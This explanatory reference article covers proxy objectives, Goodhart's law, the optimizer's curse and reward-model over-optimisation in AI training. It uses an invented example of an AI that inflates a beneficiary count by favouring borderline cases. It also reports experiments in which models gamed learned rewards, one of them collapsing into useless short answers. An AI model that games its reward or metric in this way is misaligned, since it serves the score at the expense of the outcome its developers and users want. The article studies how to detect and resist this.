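# How optimisers and adversaries exploit proxy objectives, and how objectives can be designed to resist it

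## What is a proxy objective, and what counts as an attack on one?

A proxy objective is a measurable or written stand-in for a goal that people cannot fully write down or measure. The true objective is what the designers actually want. Developers of AI systems use proxies at every stage. They train a system on a score, choose between versions of it by a score, and then instruct it in words that cover most of what they mean. The proxy and the true objective usually agree in the ordinary cases that the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. They can disagree in other cases, and a system that searches hard for a high score tends to end up in the cases where they do, as does anyone whose income depends on the score.

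Developers of the language models behind chatbots cannot directly measure whether an answer is good, so they train the model on a reward, a number that stands in for quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this number comes from human annotations, labels by other AI models, or programs that check the output. The survey counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. By that standard, every reward in use is probably misspecified for some outputs, and the practical concern is how easily an optimiser can reach those outputs.

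Some obstacles to writing a better proxy are mundane. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of journal editors, who want to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it. They can't find out in time, so they rely on what reviewers can see now. Other obstacles would remain however much data were available. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points to goals that are unknown, incoherent or in conflict. People want education to prepare students for jobs, feed their curiosity and make them informed citizens, but they disagree on the balance, and a grade average is used as a proxy for all three.

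The gap between a proxy and the intended goal is easy to confuse with the gap between a trained system's behaviour and its training objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system generally does not fully satisfy its training objective, which is itself at best a proxy. Training the system to satisfy that objective fully would not close the gap between the proxy and the goal. It might make things worse, because a system that pursued a flawed score perfectly would find more of the flaws.

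### Ten clear cases or two hundred borderline ones

The following example, invented for this reference, recurs throughout. An AI has a budget of 100 and must help as many "beneficiaries" as possible. Its designers needed a rule for what counts as a beneficiary, so they adopted a test and count anything that scores at least 0.5. A clear case, one that nobody would dispute, costs 10 to help. A borderline case that the AI has altered to score 0.51 costs 0.5. The budget therefore covers either 10 clear cases or 200 borderline ones. Because the proxy counts only the number of beneficiaries helped, the borderline plan scores twenty times higher.

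That might even be the right answer. If the borderline cases matter as much as the clear ones, then helping 200 of them beats helping 10 people or animals or whatever the clear cases are. But the AI would pick the same plan if they hardly mattered at all, because the count gives full credit at 0.51 and none at 0.49, and how much each case matters never enters the calculation. Whether a borderline case is a beneficiary is a contested judgment, meaning a question on which informed people disagree, and the cut-off settles it by fiat. (The main alternative is to keep several answers, or readings, in the objective and give each a weight.)

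The line at 0.5 is a definitional edge, which is a boundary in the proxy's definition where cases that differ little in substance get very different scores. Tax schedules can also have definitional edges. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical tax of 10% on the whole income of anyone who earns up to some threshold and 15% on the whole income of anyone above it. If the threshold is $100,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps $90,000, while someone who earns $101,000 keeps $85,850. People near the threshold may therefore start turning down work without anyone being dishonest.

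An edge does damage only if an optimiser or adversary can reach it. In computer security, the US standards agency NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. By analogy, an objective's attack surface is the set of places an optimiser or adversary can reach where the proxy can rise without serving the true objective. If each borderline case cost 50 instead of 0.5, the edge would still exist, but the budget would cover only two borderline cases or ten clear ones, so clear cases would give the higher count.

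Optimisation pressure is how hard the system maximises the proxy, for example how many training steps it takes or how many candidate plans it compares. An AI that compares five ordinary plans for spending the budget will probably not find the trick with 0.51, but one that compares a million probably will.

A metric attack is any behaviour, deliberate or not, that raises the proxy by exploiting its definition without serving the true objective. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, and their formal definitions are a bit narrower. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022. A policy is a rule for how to behave, and a proxy is hackable if there are two policies where the one that scores strictly higher on the proxy is strictly worse by the true objective. "Help 200 borderline cases" and "help 10 clear cases"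 are such a pair if the first scores higher on the proxy but does less good. A proxy can therefore be hackable before any system has hacked it. This definition also requires the true objective to go down, which a metric attack does not. For example, a chatbot that pads its answers with harmless filler to please a grader is carrying out a metric attack even though the answers are no worse, because it gains credit for nothing.

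### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than modern AI and comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the British economist Charles Goodhart reposted on a central-banking blog, stresses that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

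He meant it half as a joke. In an interview Radix UK published in *Big data*, he said he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. She was adapting a line Keith Hoskin had written the year before. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's original, and stronger. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities *tends* to collapse under pressure. The popular version drops "tends", so a reader could come away thinking that every target is worthless, when plenty of them still work tolerably well.

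Goodhart may not have been first, either. Manheim gives priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, but notes that the two described slightly different phenomena. Campbell saw people exploit the metrics that others judged them by, while Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system fail once somebody changes its rules.

### Four ways the link breaks

In his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers "(at least) four different mechanisms". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described these more formally. Each possible state of the world *s* has a goal value *G(s)* and a metric value *M(s)*. A regulator, meaning whoever is in charge, cares about *G* but can see only *M*, and so admits only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* is one way of applying pressure. The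 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, announced the paper with examples that illustrate the differences between the mechanisms using height and skill at basketball. Height is the proxy and skill is the goal in all but the example of the causal mechanism.

In the regressional case, the metric is the goal plus noise, *M = G + X*. A state with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but its *X* is probably also high by chance, so *G* will predictably be lower than *M* suggests. MIRI's *New paper* uses height as a metric for basketball ability. The best player in its example is 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. Decision theorists call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse.

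The extremal case concerns states so unusual that nobody has checked whether the proxy still tracks the goal there. Height would be a misleading proxy for athletic ability in the case of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8'11" (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A proxy can fail at extremes because the model behind it was always too simple and only fit the range where people had data, or because the world works differently there, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit and the gauge starts to read low.

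A causal failure happens when an action improves the proxy without affecting the goal. MIRI gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Playing can improve their skill (the proxy) but not their height (the goal), because height contributes to basketball skill and not the other way round.

In the adversarial case, someone whose aims differ from the regulator's knows which metric the regulator uses and acts on that knowledge. For example, aspiring professionals lie about their height when they are selected on it.

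This last category has drawn the most criticism. The first three describe distributions and causes, while the fourth describes who is involved. An adversary still has to work through some mechanism. The player who lies about his height, for example, is making a causal intervention on the metric, so one failure can be both causal and adversarial, which is awkward for a taxonomy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the mixed definitions and to the category's breadth. Its author has since accepted the mixed definitions, because no single formalism seems to capture everything people mean by Goodhart's law. A milder complaint about breadth remains, which is that the one label hides several different ways of setting up bad incentives for an agent.

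I think — no reader needs much persuading on that point once they see Manheim's own attempt to subdivide the category.

 

That list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, has five forms. They include feeding false reviews into a rating system, chess engines choosing the openings where their opponent is weakest, and "accidental steering", where several parties with harmless aims jointly push a system into a state that none of them foresaw. Accidental steering involves no adversary in the ordinary sense. In a reply to the blog post, Manheim granted that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every multi-agent failure is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

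The same post's second objection is that the regressional case isn't Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure at seven feet as at six, and the measure hasn't failed. This seems right about basketball but is less clear for the central banks. They picked the most stable-looking relationship out of several, and some of that stability was presumably luck, so the chosen relationship was likely to weaken the most even if no bank or borrower changed its behaviour. It is hard to say how much of the breakdown this explains.

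Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* tries to do away with the mixture by treating every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram, whether about which variables affect which, the form of the effect, or the distribution of the random parts. An adversary is then just one reason why the world differs between learning and acting. This is tidier, but it plays down an important difference. An adversary seeks out a proxy's weak spots, whereas ordinary drift has no tendency to move towards them. Mateusz concedes as much in one example, where plans that cope with random noise will probably fail against noise that an opponent has selected. Asking who applies the pressure is therefore still useful, as long as one treats that as a separate question from how the link breaks.

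### The optimiser and the outsider

The optimiser itself can be an attacker, even without intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the research on reward hacking as showing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy rather than of the optimiser's intent. In the beneficiary example, the AI does not need to know that its designers would object, or to have any view about what a beneficiary is. Sorting a spreadsheet by heads per unit of budget would also put the borderline cases at the top.

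The other attacker is an outside party who profits from the score. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this situation. A statistician fits a model to undistorted historical data and publishes it. Future applicants, say for credit, can see how much weight the model gives to each fact about them, and they can pay to distort those facts. In the simplest version, distorting a fact by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how hard the fact is to fake. If the model gives the fact a weight *β*, the applicant's best choice is to distort it by *β/c*, which raises the prediction by *β*²*/c*. With a weight of 2 and *c* = 4, the applicant shifts the fact by 0.5, pays 0.5 and raises the prediction by 1. Doubling the weight would quadruple the gain, so applicants have most reason to fake the facts on which the model relies most.

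Now suppose that somebody owns the borderline cases and receives the money the AI spends on them. This owner can get the cases to 0.51 and then present them to the AI. Even if the AI is a weak optimiser that looks at only a few plans, it will still choose them, because the owner has already searched for the weak spot. Reducing the AI's optimisation pressure might well have been enough against the first kind of attack, but it does little here. A patch term, which is a penalty aimed at one known exploit, won't necessarily stop an owner who can read the new rule and adjust.

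The owner may appear only after the programme starts. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras. *Proxyeconomics* claims more generally that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. If an AI pays for everything that scores 0.51, people have a reason to manufacture things that score 0.51, and the supply of borderline cases will then depend on the budget.

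## Why does optimisation find the errors in a score?

The highest score on a list tends to overstate the value of the option it belongs to, even if nobody has gamed the score and every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows how this happens when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose three options all have a true value of exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But she picks the option with the highest estimate, and because the options are equally good, that is the one with the highest error. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so on average she expects 0.85 and gets 0. With ten options, the average overestimate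 is 1.54. For larger numbers of options, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with the formula (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for 1,000 options. The overestimate keeps growing with the number of options, but going from 10 to 1,000 options only about doubles it.

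The effect does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019) shows this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the option the analyst picked with the truly best one. The picked option has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate is zero on average, because nobody selected that option for its estimate. The picked option's average overestimate is therefore zero or more.

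The average overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives this figure in place of the original article's 0.22, which came from a mistake in the simulation.) Errors that all options share don't cause an average overestimate. If two options are equally good, each estimate might be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. When the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will pick an option with a high estimate. When the errors always coincide, she overestimates half of the time and underestimates the other half, so her average error is zero.

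So far the analyst has lost nothing by selecting, because her options were equally good. She does lose when the options that are hardest to estimate are also bad. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five that each lose $20, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

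Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount high estimates by combining them with a prior, a belief about how valuable such options usually are. If true values and errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst should cut an estimate of 3.24 to 1.62. This removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the probabilities, which seems a fair question. Arbital adds that a wide enough search will also find the options for which the prior or the assumed size of the errors is most wrong.

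### Errors in the definition of value

The optimizer's curse concerns mistaken estimates of a well-defined quantity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* for the case where the definition of the quantity is also wrong. According to Arbital, an agent that powerfully optimises a proxy *U* will implicitly seek out places where *U* is higher than the true values *V*. This happens because the agent looks only for very high values of *U*, and an unusually large share of those are places where *U* overstates *V*.

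The AI that helps beneficiaries has this problem without any measurement error. There really are 200 borderline cases, and each scores 0.51. If each is worth a hundredth of a clear case, the borderline plan is worth 2 and the clear plan 10, but their scores by count are 200 and 10. Of all the plans the AI could compare, the highest-scoring one also has the most inflated score.

Arbital distinguishes between the AI's current estimate of its target, the formal target that its designers gave it, and what the designers value. As the AI learns more about the world, its estimate approaches the formal target, and the ordinary optimizer's curse fades. But better data does not reduce the difference between the formal target and the designers' values.

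Strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy does not always end badly. Arbital credits Garrabrant with an example in which the goal and the proxy are positively correlated and jointly normal. Somebody who can see only the proxy should still pick its maximum, and will probably get a very high goal value, though not as high as the proxy suggests. The article contrasts this with an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Happy people smile more than usual, so the best outcome for happiness scores fairly well on smiles, but the outcome that maximises smiles is a universe of molecule-sized smiley faces with no happiness in it. According to Arbital, nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies.

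### The tail of the error

Later mathematical work gives part of the answer. In the regressional equation *M = G + X*, a very high *M* could come from a high goal value *G*, a large error *X* or some of both. Which is most likely depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how fast extreme values of each become rare. With a normal distribution, a value of ten standard deviations is tens of quadrillions of times rarer than a value of five. With a power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³, doubling *x* makes exceeding it only eight times rarer, however large *x* already is. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error.

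*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines several cases in which only the options with the highest *M* are kept. It tracks the correlation between *M* and *G* among those options as the fraction kept shrinks. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further selection is useless, while in the strong form it turns negative and further selection does harm. In all but one worst case, the paper assumes that the error is independent of the goal.

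| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while the correlation falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal | The correlation approaches 1 |
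| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal | The correlation turns negative |

Among options that clear a high threshold, the correlation between score and goal value can turn negative even when the error is independent of the goal. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to clear the threshold. Under a power law, errors that exceed a given level do so by an average amount proportional to that level. The worse options therefore overshoot the threshold by more on average, and tend to score higher than the better options that also cleared it.

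El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective an optimiser can safely be when the goal is bounded and the proxy's error follows a power law. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are specific to that case. In a simulation where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

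The weak form covers two situations, since the goal can either stall or keep improving as the correlation vanishes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the second situation *benign*. The proxy no longer indicates which of the top options is better, yet the goal still approaches its maximum, as in Garrabrant's example. The paper also redefines the other two terms by the goal itself. "Weak" means that the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" means that it falls to its minimum. By that stricter standard, the uniform goal with a power-law error is no longer a strong case, because the goal only falls back to its average.

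### Heavy-tailed error under a drift penalty

When developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this training. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and averages this over the outputs of the new policy. Developers hope that a policy close to the reference will keep producing outputs for which the reward is accurate.

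*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that limiting KL divergence from a reference policy can fail completely to prevent over-optimisation of the reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. When the heavy tail comes from the reward's error and the true objective is light-tailed, such policies can be no better than the reference policy by the true objective.

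For example, suppose the reference policy earns a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*², so that it earns more than a million once in a trillion outputs. If a new policy produces those outputs once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. If the probability were instead *e*^(−*t*), a reward above a million would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10, and the KL penalty would be large enough to matter.

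Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the goal are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the true value grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty. They found the same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only outputs above a threshold, so the problem with heavy tails isn't specific to KL divergence.

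Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed rewards, using two open ones built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 strings from a chat model with the larger one, then searched for strings with extreme rewards. The distributions looked light-tailed on the whole, though the larger model's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. A policy that used the best string from the search 1% of the time would have incurred over 13 units of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about others. The reward is also only an indirect guide to the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true value.

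The theorem also proves only that the catastrophic policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A model has no obvious way to learn to produce a one-in-a-trillion output that is never sampled during training.

### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which seems unlikely for real proxies. The count of beneficiaries, for example, overstates a plan's value most when the plan does things that barely matter, so its error is largest where the true value is lowest. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. Their pessimistic theorem about the drift penalty holds without it, but their optimistic theorem requires it, and they report that the optimistic result becomes false when the assumption is weakened in the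 obvious ways.

Dependence between the goal and the error can make selection by the proxy work better or worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, where *a* is larger than *b*. Among options whose proxy value exceeds a high threshold *m*, the average goal is approximately *m*(*a + c*)/(*a + b + 2c*). With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and independent errors, that is 0.8*m*. With a covariance of −1 it rises to *m*, because the proxy tends to underrate good options, so one that still scores highly must be very good. With a covariance of +1 it falls to about 0.71*m*. In all three cases, the average goal grows with the threshold.

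Heavy tails change this. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a second case in which the error follows a power law and the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the average goal towards zero, the lowest value the goal can take. The average falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter for one choice of tail, and to an eighth for a lighter one. The rule that heavier tails are worse therefore also depends on the error being independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption in only one theorem, which shows that stricter selection can push the average goal down without limit if the error has a mean of zero at every level of the goal but a thicker tail where the goal is more negative.

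*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws on these theorems to argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The theorems support the first claim much better than the second. They show that the outcome depends on the joint distribution of goal and error far out in the tail, where developers have the least data. But this lack of data also makes it hard to call any one outcome the default, and if the distributions are normal, the result can still be benign when goal and error are not independent. Developers need experiments to find out which case a given score resembles.

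### Over-optimisation in experiments

The best-known experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They optimised against a fixed, learned reward model (the proxy) and tracked a separate "gold" reward that stood in for the true objective. The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Researchers now call this pattern over-optimisation, and it has become the standard picture of Goodhart's law in machine learning.

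*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reproduced it in a setting small enough to see what goes wrong. Each task has a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's gold reward is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the right output. The paper uses best-of-*N* selection, which generates *N* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The score comes from one of two checkers. One runs each candidate, and the other is a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, that uses only the program's length and which steps and pairs of steps appear in it.

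With a single candidate, both methods earn an average gold reward of 0.079 over 60 tasks. When candidates are selected by running the code, the average climbs steadily to 0.83 at *N* = 2,048. When the learned checker selects them, the average peaks near *N* = 512 and falls to 0.10 at *N* = 2,048, while the checker's own score for its picks keeps rising.

The steady climb is unsurprising, because the experiment defines the true objective as the result of running the code, and picking the best of more candidates by that same measure can't lower it on average. The learned checker's collapse is more informative, though even at the end of it the checker does slightly better than no selection.

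It also doesn't always happen. Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the comparison with about ten billion possible programs and 120 tasks. With a similarly simple checker, the gold reward levelled off, at 0.191 for *N* = 256 and 0.184 for *N* = 4,096, a drop that could easily be chance. With a stronger checker, which used 359 features, the gold reward kept rising throughout and reached 0.357. Both checkers captured a shrinking share of the gold reward that running the code would have achieved, ending at 32% for the simple checker and 59% for the stronger one.

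The optimizer's curse explains why the gold reward lags behind the checker's score, but not why it can drop as the search widens. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that if the score and the gold reward are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, the selected candidate's gold reward averages *ρ* times its score, in standard units. The best of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 3.24, so with *ρ* = 0.5 its gold reward averages 1.62. With more candidates, the average gold reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires more structured errors, such as when the checker overrates a feature and a wider search finds candidates with more of it. Correlation on ordinary candidates was also a poor guide to performance under selection. The simple checker had a correlation of about 0.5 but achieved only 32% of what was possible, while language models that judged code without running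 it had a correlation of about 0.12 and achieved 74% at *N* = 32.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested language models closer to those developers use. They had a weaker and a stronger Claude model judge answers to short Python exercises. The weaker judge's share of the achievable reward fell from 84% at *N* = 2 to 73% at *N* = 32. The stronger one's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Even with honest answers, the weaker judge made large errors. Among 32 answers to a problem, it overrated the most overrated one by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit on the damage, not a forecast, because identifying that answer requires knowing the true results, and the judge may prefer a different one.

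Training can apply more optimisation pressure than picking from 32 samples. In the same work, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps against a frozen learned reward. Its proxy reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the reward from running its code peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, as the model came to give useless answers of about 17 tokens. A matched run that trained directly on the results of running the code also fell, from 0.69 to 0.46, so the proxy doesn't account for the whole decline. Both figures come from one random seed, but the difference between 0.46 and 0.06 is large, and the rise and fall under the proxy matches the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

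### Where the defect lies

The damage from over-optimisation depends more on where the score is wrong than on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, though distance does matter. Researchers often plot over-optimisation against KL divergence, which suggests that distance causes the damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows the greater effect of the defect's location with a small exact example, in which a system has five possible outputs and two proxies are wrong in different places.

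| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which the reference policy rarely produces. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and already makes up half of the output. Without any selection, the average true reward is 0.3085.

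Under best-of-2 selection, the two proxies move the policy about the same distance, with a KL divergence of 0.14 for A and 0.17 for B. But the true reward rises to 0.48 under A and falls to 0.18 under B. Under A it peaks at 0.68 when *N* = 8, at a distance of 1.11. Under B it falls to zero at a shorter distance, 0.69, which is the furthest B can move the policy because all the probability is then on output a.

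Proxy A lowers the true reward later than proxy B does. By *N* = 100, selection picks d and e often enough to bring the true reward down to 0.29, just below its starting point, and the true reward eventually approaches 0.10. These early gains followed by losses form the familiar over-optimisation curve. Proxy B produces no early gains, so an evaluator who waited for a peak before stopping would never see one.

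Limiting the kind of change an optimiser can make gives no general protection either. Wahi also tried a restricted method, meant as a rough stand-in for rewriting a prompt, that can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. It ended with a true reward of 0.60 under proxy A, because it could not concentrate probability on the rare output e, but 0.04 under proxy B.

Distance does put a ceiling on one thing. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width *W*, then a policy at distance *d* can increase the average overstatement by at most *W*√(*d*/2). For best-of-2 under proxy B, this allows an increase of 0.27, and the actual increase is 0.23. The bound is useful, whatever one thinks of drift penalties as a defence, but it limits new errors and leaves untouched those that the reference policy already makes. Nor does a larger permitted distance imply a larger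 actual error. In another of Wahi's examples, with three outputs, a set of policies that reaches a distance of 0.280 has a smaller maximum overstatement than one that reaches only 0.013, because the more distant policy moves away from the overrated output. (The true reward there is zero throughout, so the example concerns the overstatement alone.)

In the beneficiary example, how common the defect is among plans can change while the rule stays the same. When the programme starts, cases that somebody has nudged to 0.51 are rare. This resembles proxy A, and mild optimisation probably helps. Once an owner has flooded the market with such cases, many ordinary plans contain them, as with proxy B, and even picking the better of two plans could make the outcome worse.

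## When does maximising a proxy do harm?

Whether the borderline plan does harm depends on what a borderline case is worth and on what the AI would have done instead. If a borderline case is worth a twentieth of a clear one, helping 200 borderline cases does as much good as helping 10 clear ones. If it is worth less than that but more than nothing, the borderline plan does less good than the clear one but more than leaving the budget unspent. Theorists who study proxy failure also compare the outcome with different things. Some use the best outcome available, some the starting point, and some any other policy, and this choice affects how alarming their results sound.

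### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that omits part of what people value. The state of the world is a list of features. True utility rises with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Each feature has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so a cost function that rises with every feature must stay at or below zero. The optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

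If this process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be the proxy's maximum. The optimiser makes this trade however small the gain and however large the loss of true utility, because it doesn't take that loss into account. The beneficiary AI does the same when it swaps clear cases for borderline ones, limited only by the test's cut-off at 0.5.

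Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature has a value of 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no feature can fall below 0, maximising the proxy sets these two at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell optimised this proxy from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose, levelled off and then dropped below its initial value. The same happened with every other pair of features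 in the proxy.

Driving a feature to its minimum is not always disastrous, though. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can be negative, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. The proxy is highest when *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, which gives a true utility of about 4.25. Maximising the proxy therefore lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2).

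Most of the damage comes late. An optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and wastes nothing could pass through these states:

| *x* | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) can use spare resources to raise *x* to 4 without reducing *y*, so its true utility climbs from 4 to 6. It then gives up two units of *y* to gain the last quarter of a unit of *x*, and its true utility falls to 4.25. Both runs show the rise and fall typical of over-optimisation, but only the other run ends below its starting point.

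The trade gets worse because each extra unit of *x* takes twice as many resources as the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the gain in true utility per unit of resources put into it. At (3, 3) the two features are equally sensitive. At the proxy's maximum, *y* is 19 times as sensitive as *x*, but the optimiser still puts all its resources into *x*.

### Compactness and balance

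A second theorem in the same work gives a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which the damage has no limit. Ignoring the lower bounds, take all the states that satisfy the cost limit and have at least a certain true utility. Compactness holds if this set is closed and bounded for every level of utility. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either break the cost limit or reduce true utility below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a low enough bound on an omitted feature guarantees that optimisation will push true utility down to any given level if and only if Compactness holds. The example with *x* and *y* satisfies the condition, because *x* can never exceed 4.32 however low *y* goes. If *y* could fall to −100, the proxy's maximum would have a true utility of about −95.7.

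Neth objects that the theorem describes what would happen if the bounds were low, which they may not be. Compactness holds for the person who starts at (2, 2), but they end up better off because *y* cannot go below 0. He also objects that Compactness excludes every true utility function with a worst possible level. If an S-shaped curve squeezes *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1, the ranking of states stays the same and maximising *x* still takes someone from (3, 3) to a worse state, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for harm.

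Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it cannot reach any of these states when the condition holds. It may still raise true utility above its starting level, as it does from (2, 2).

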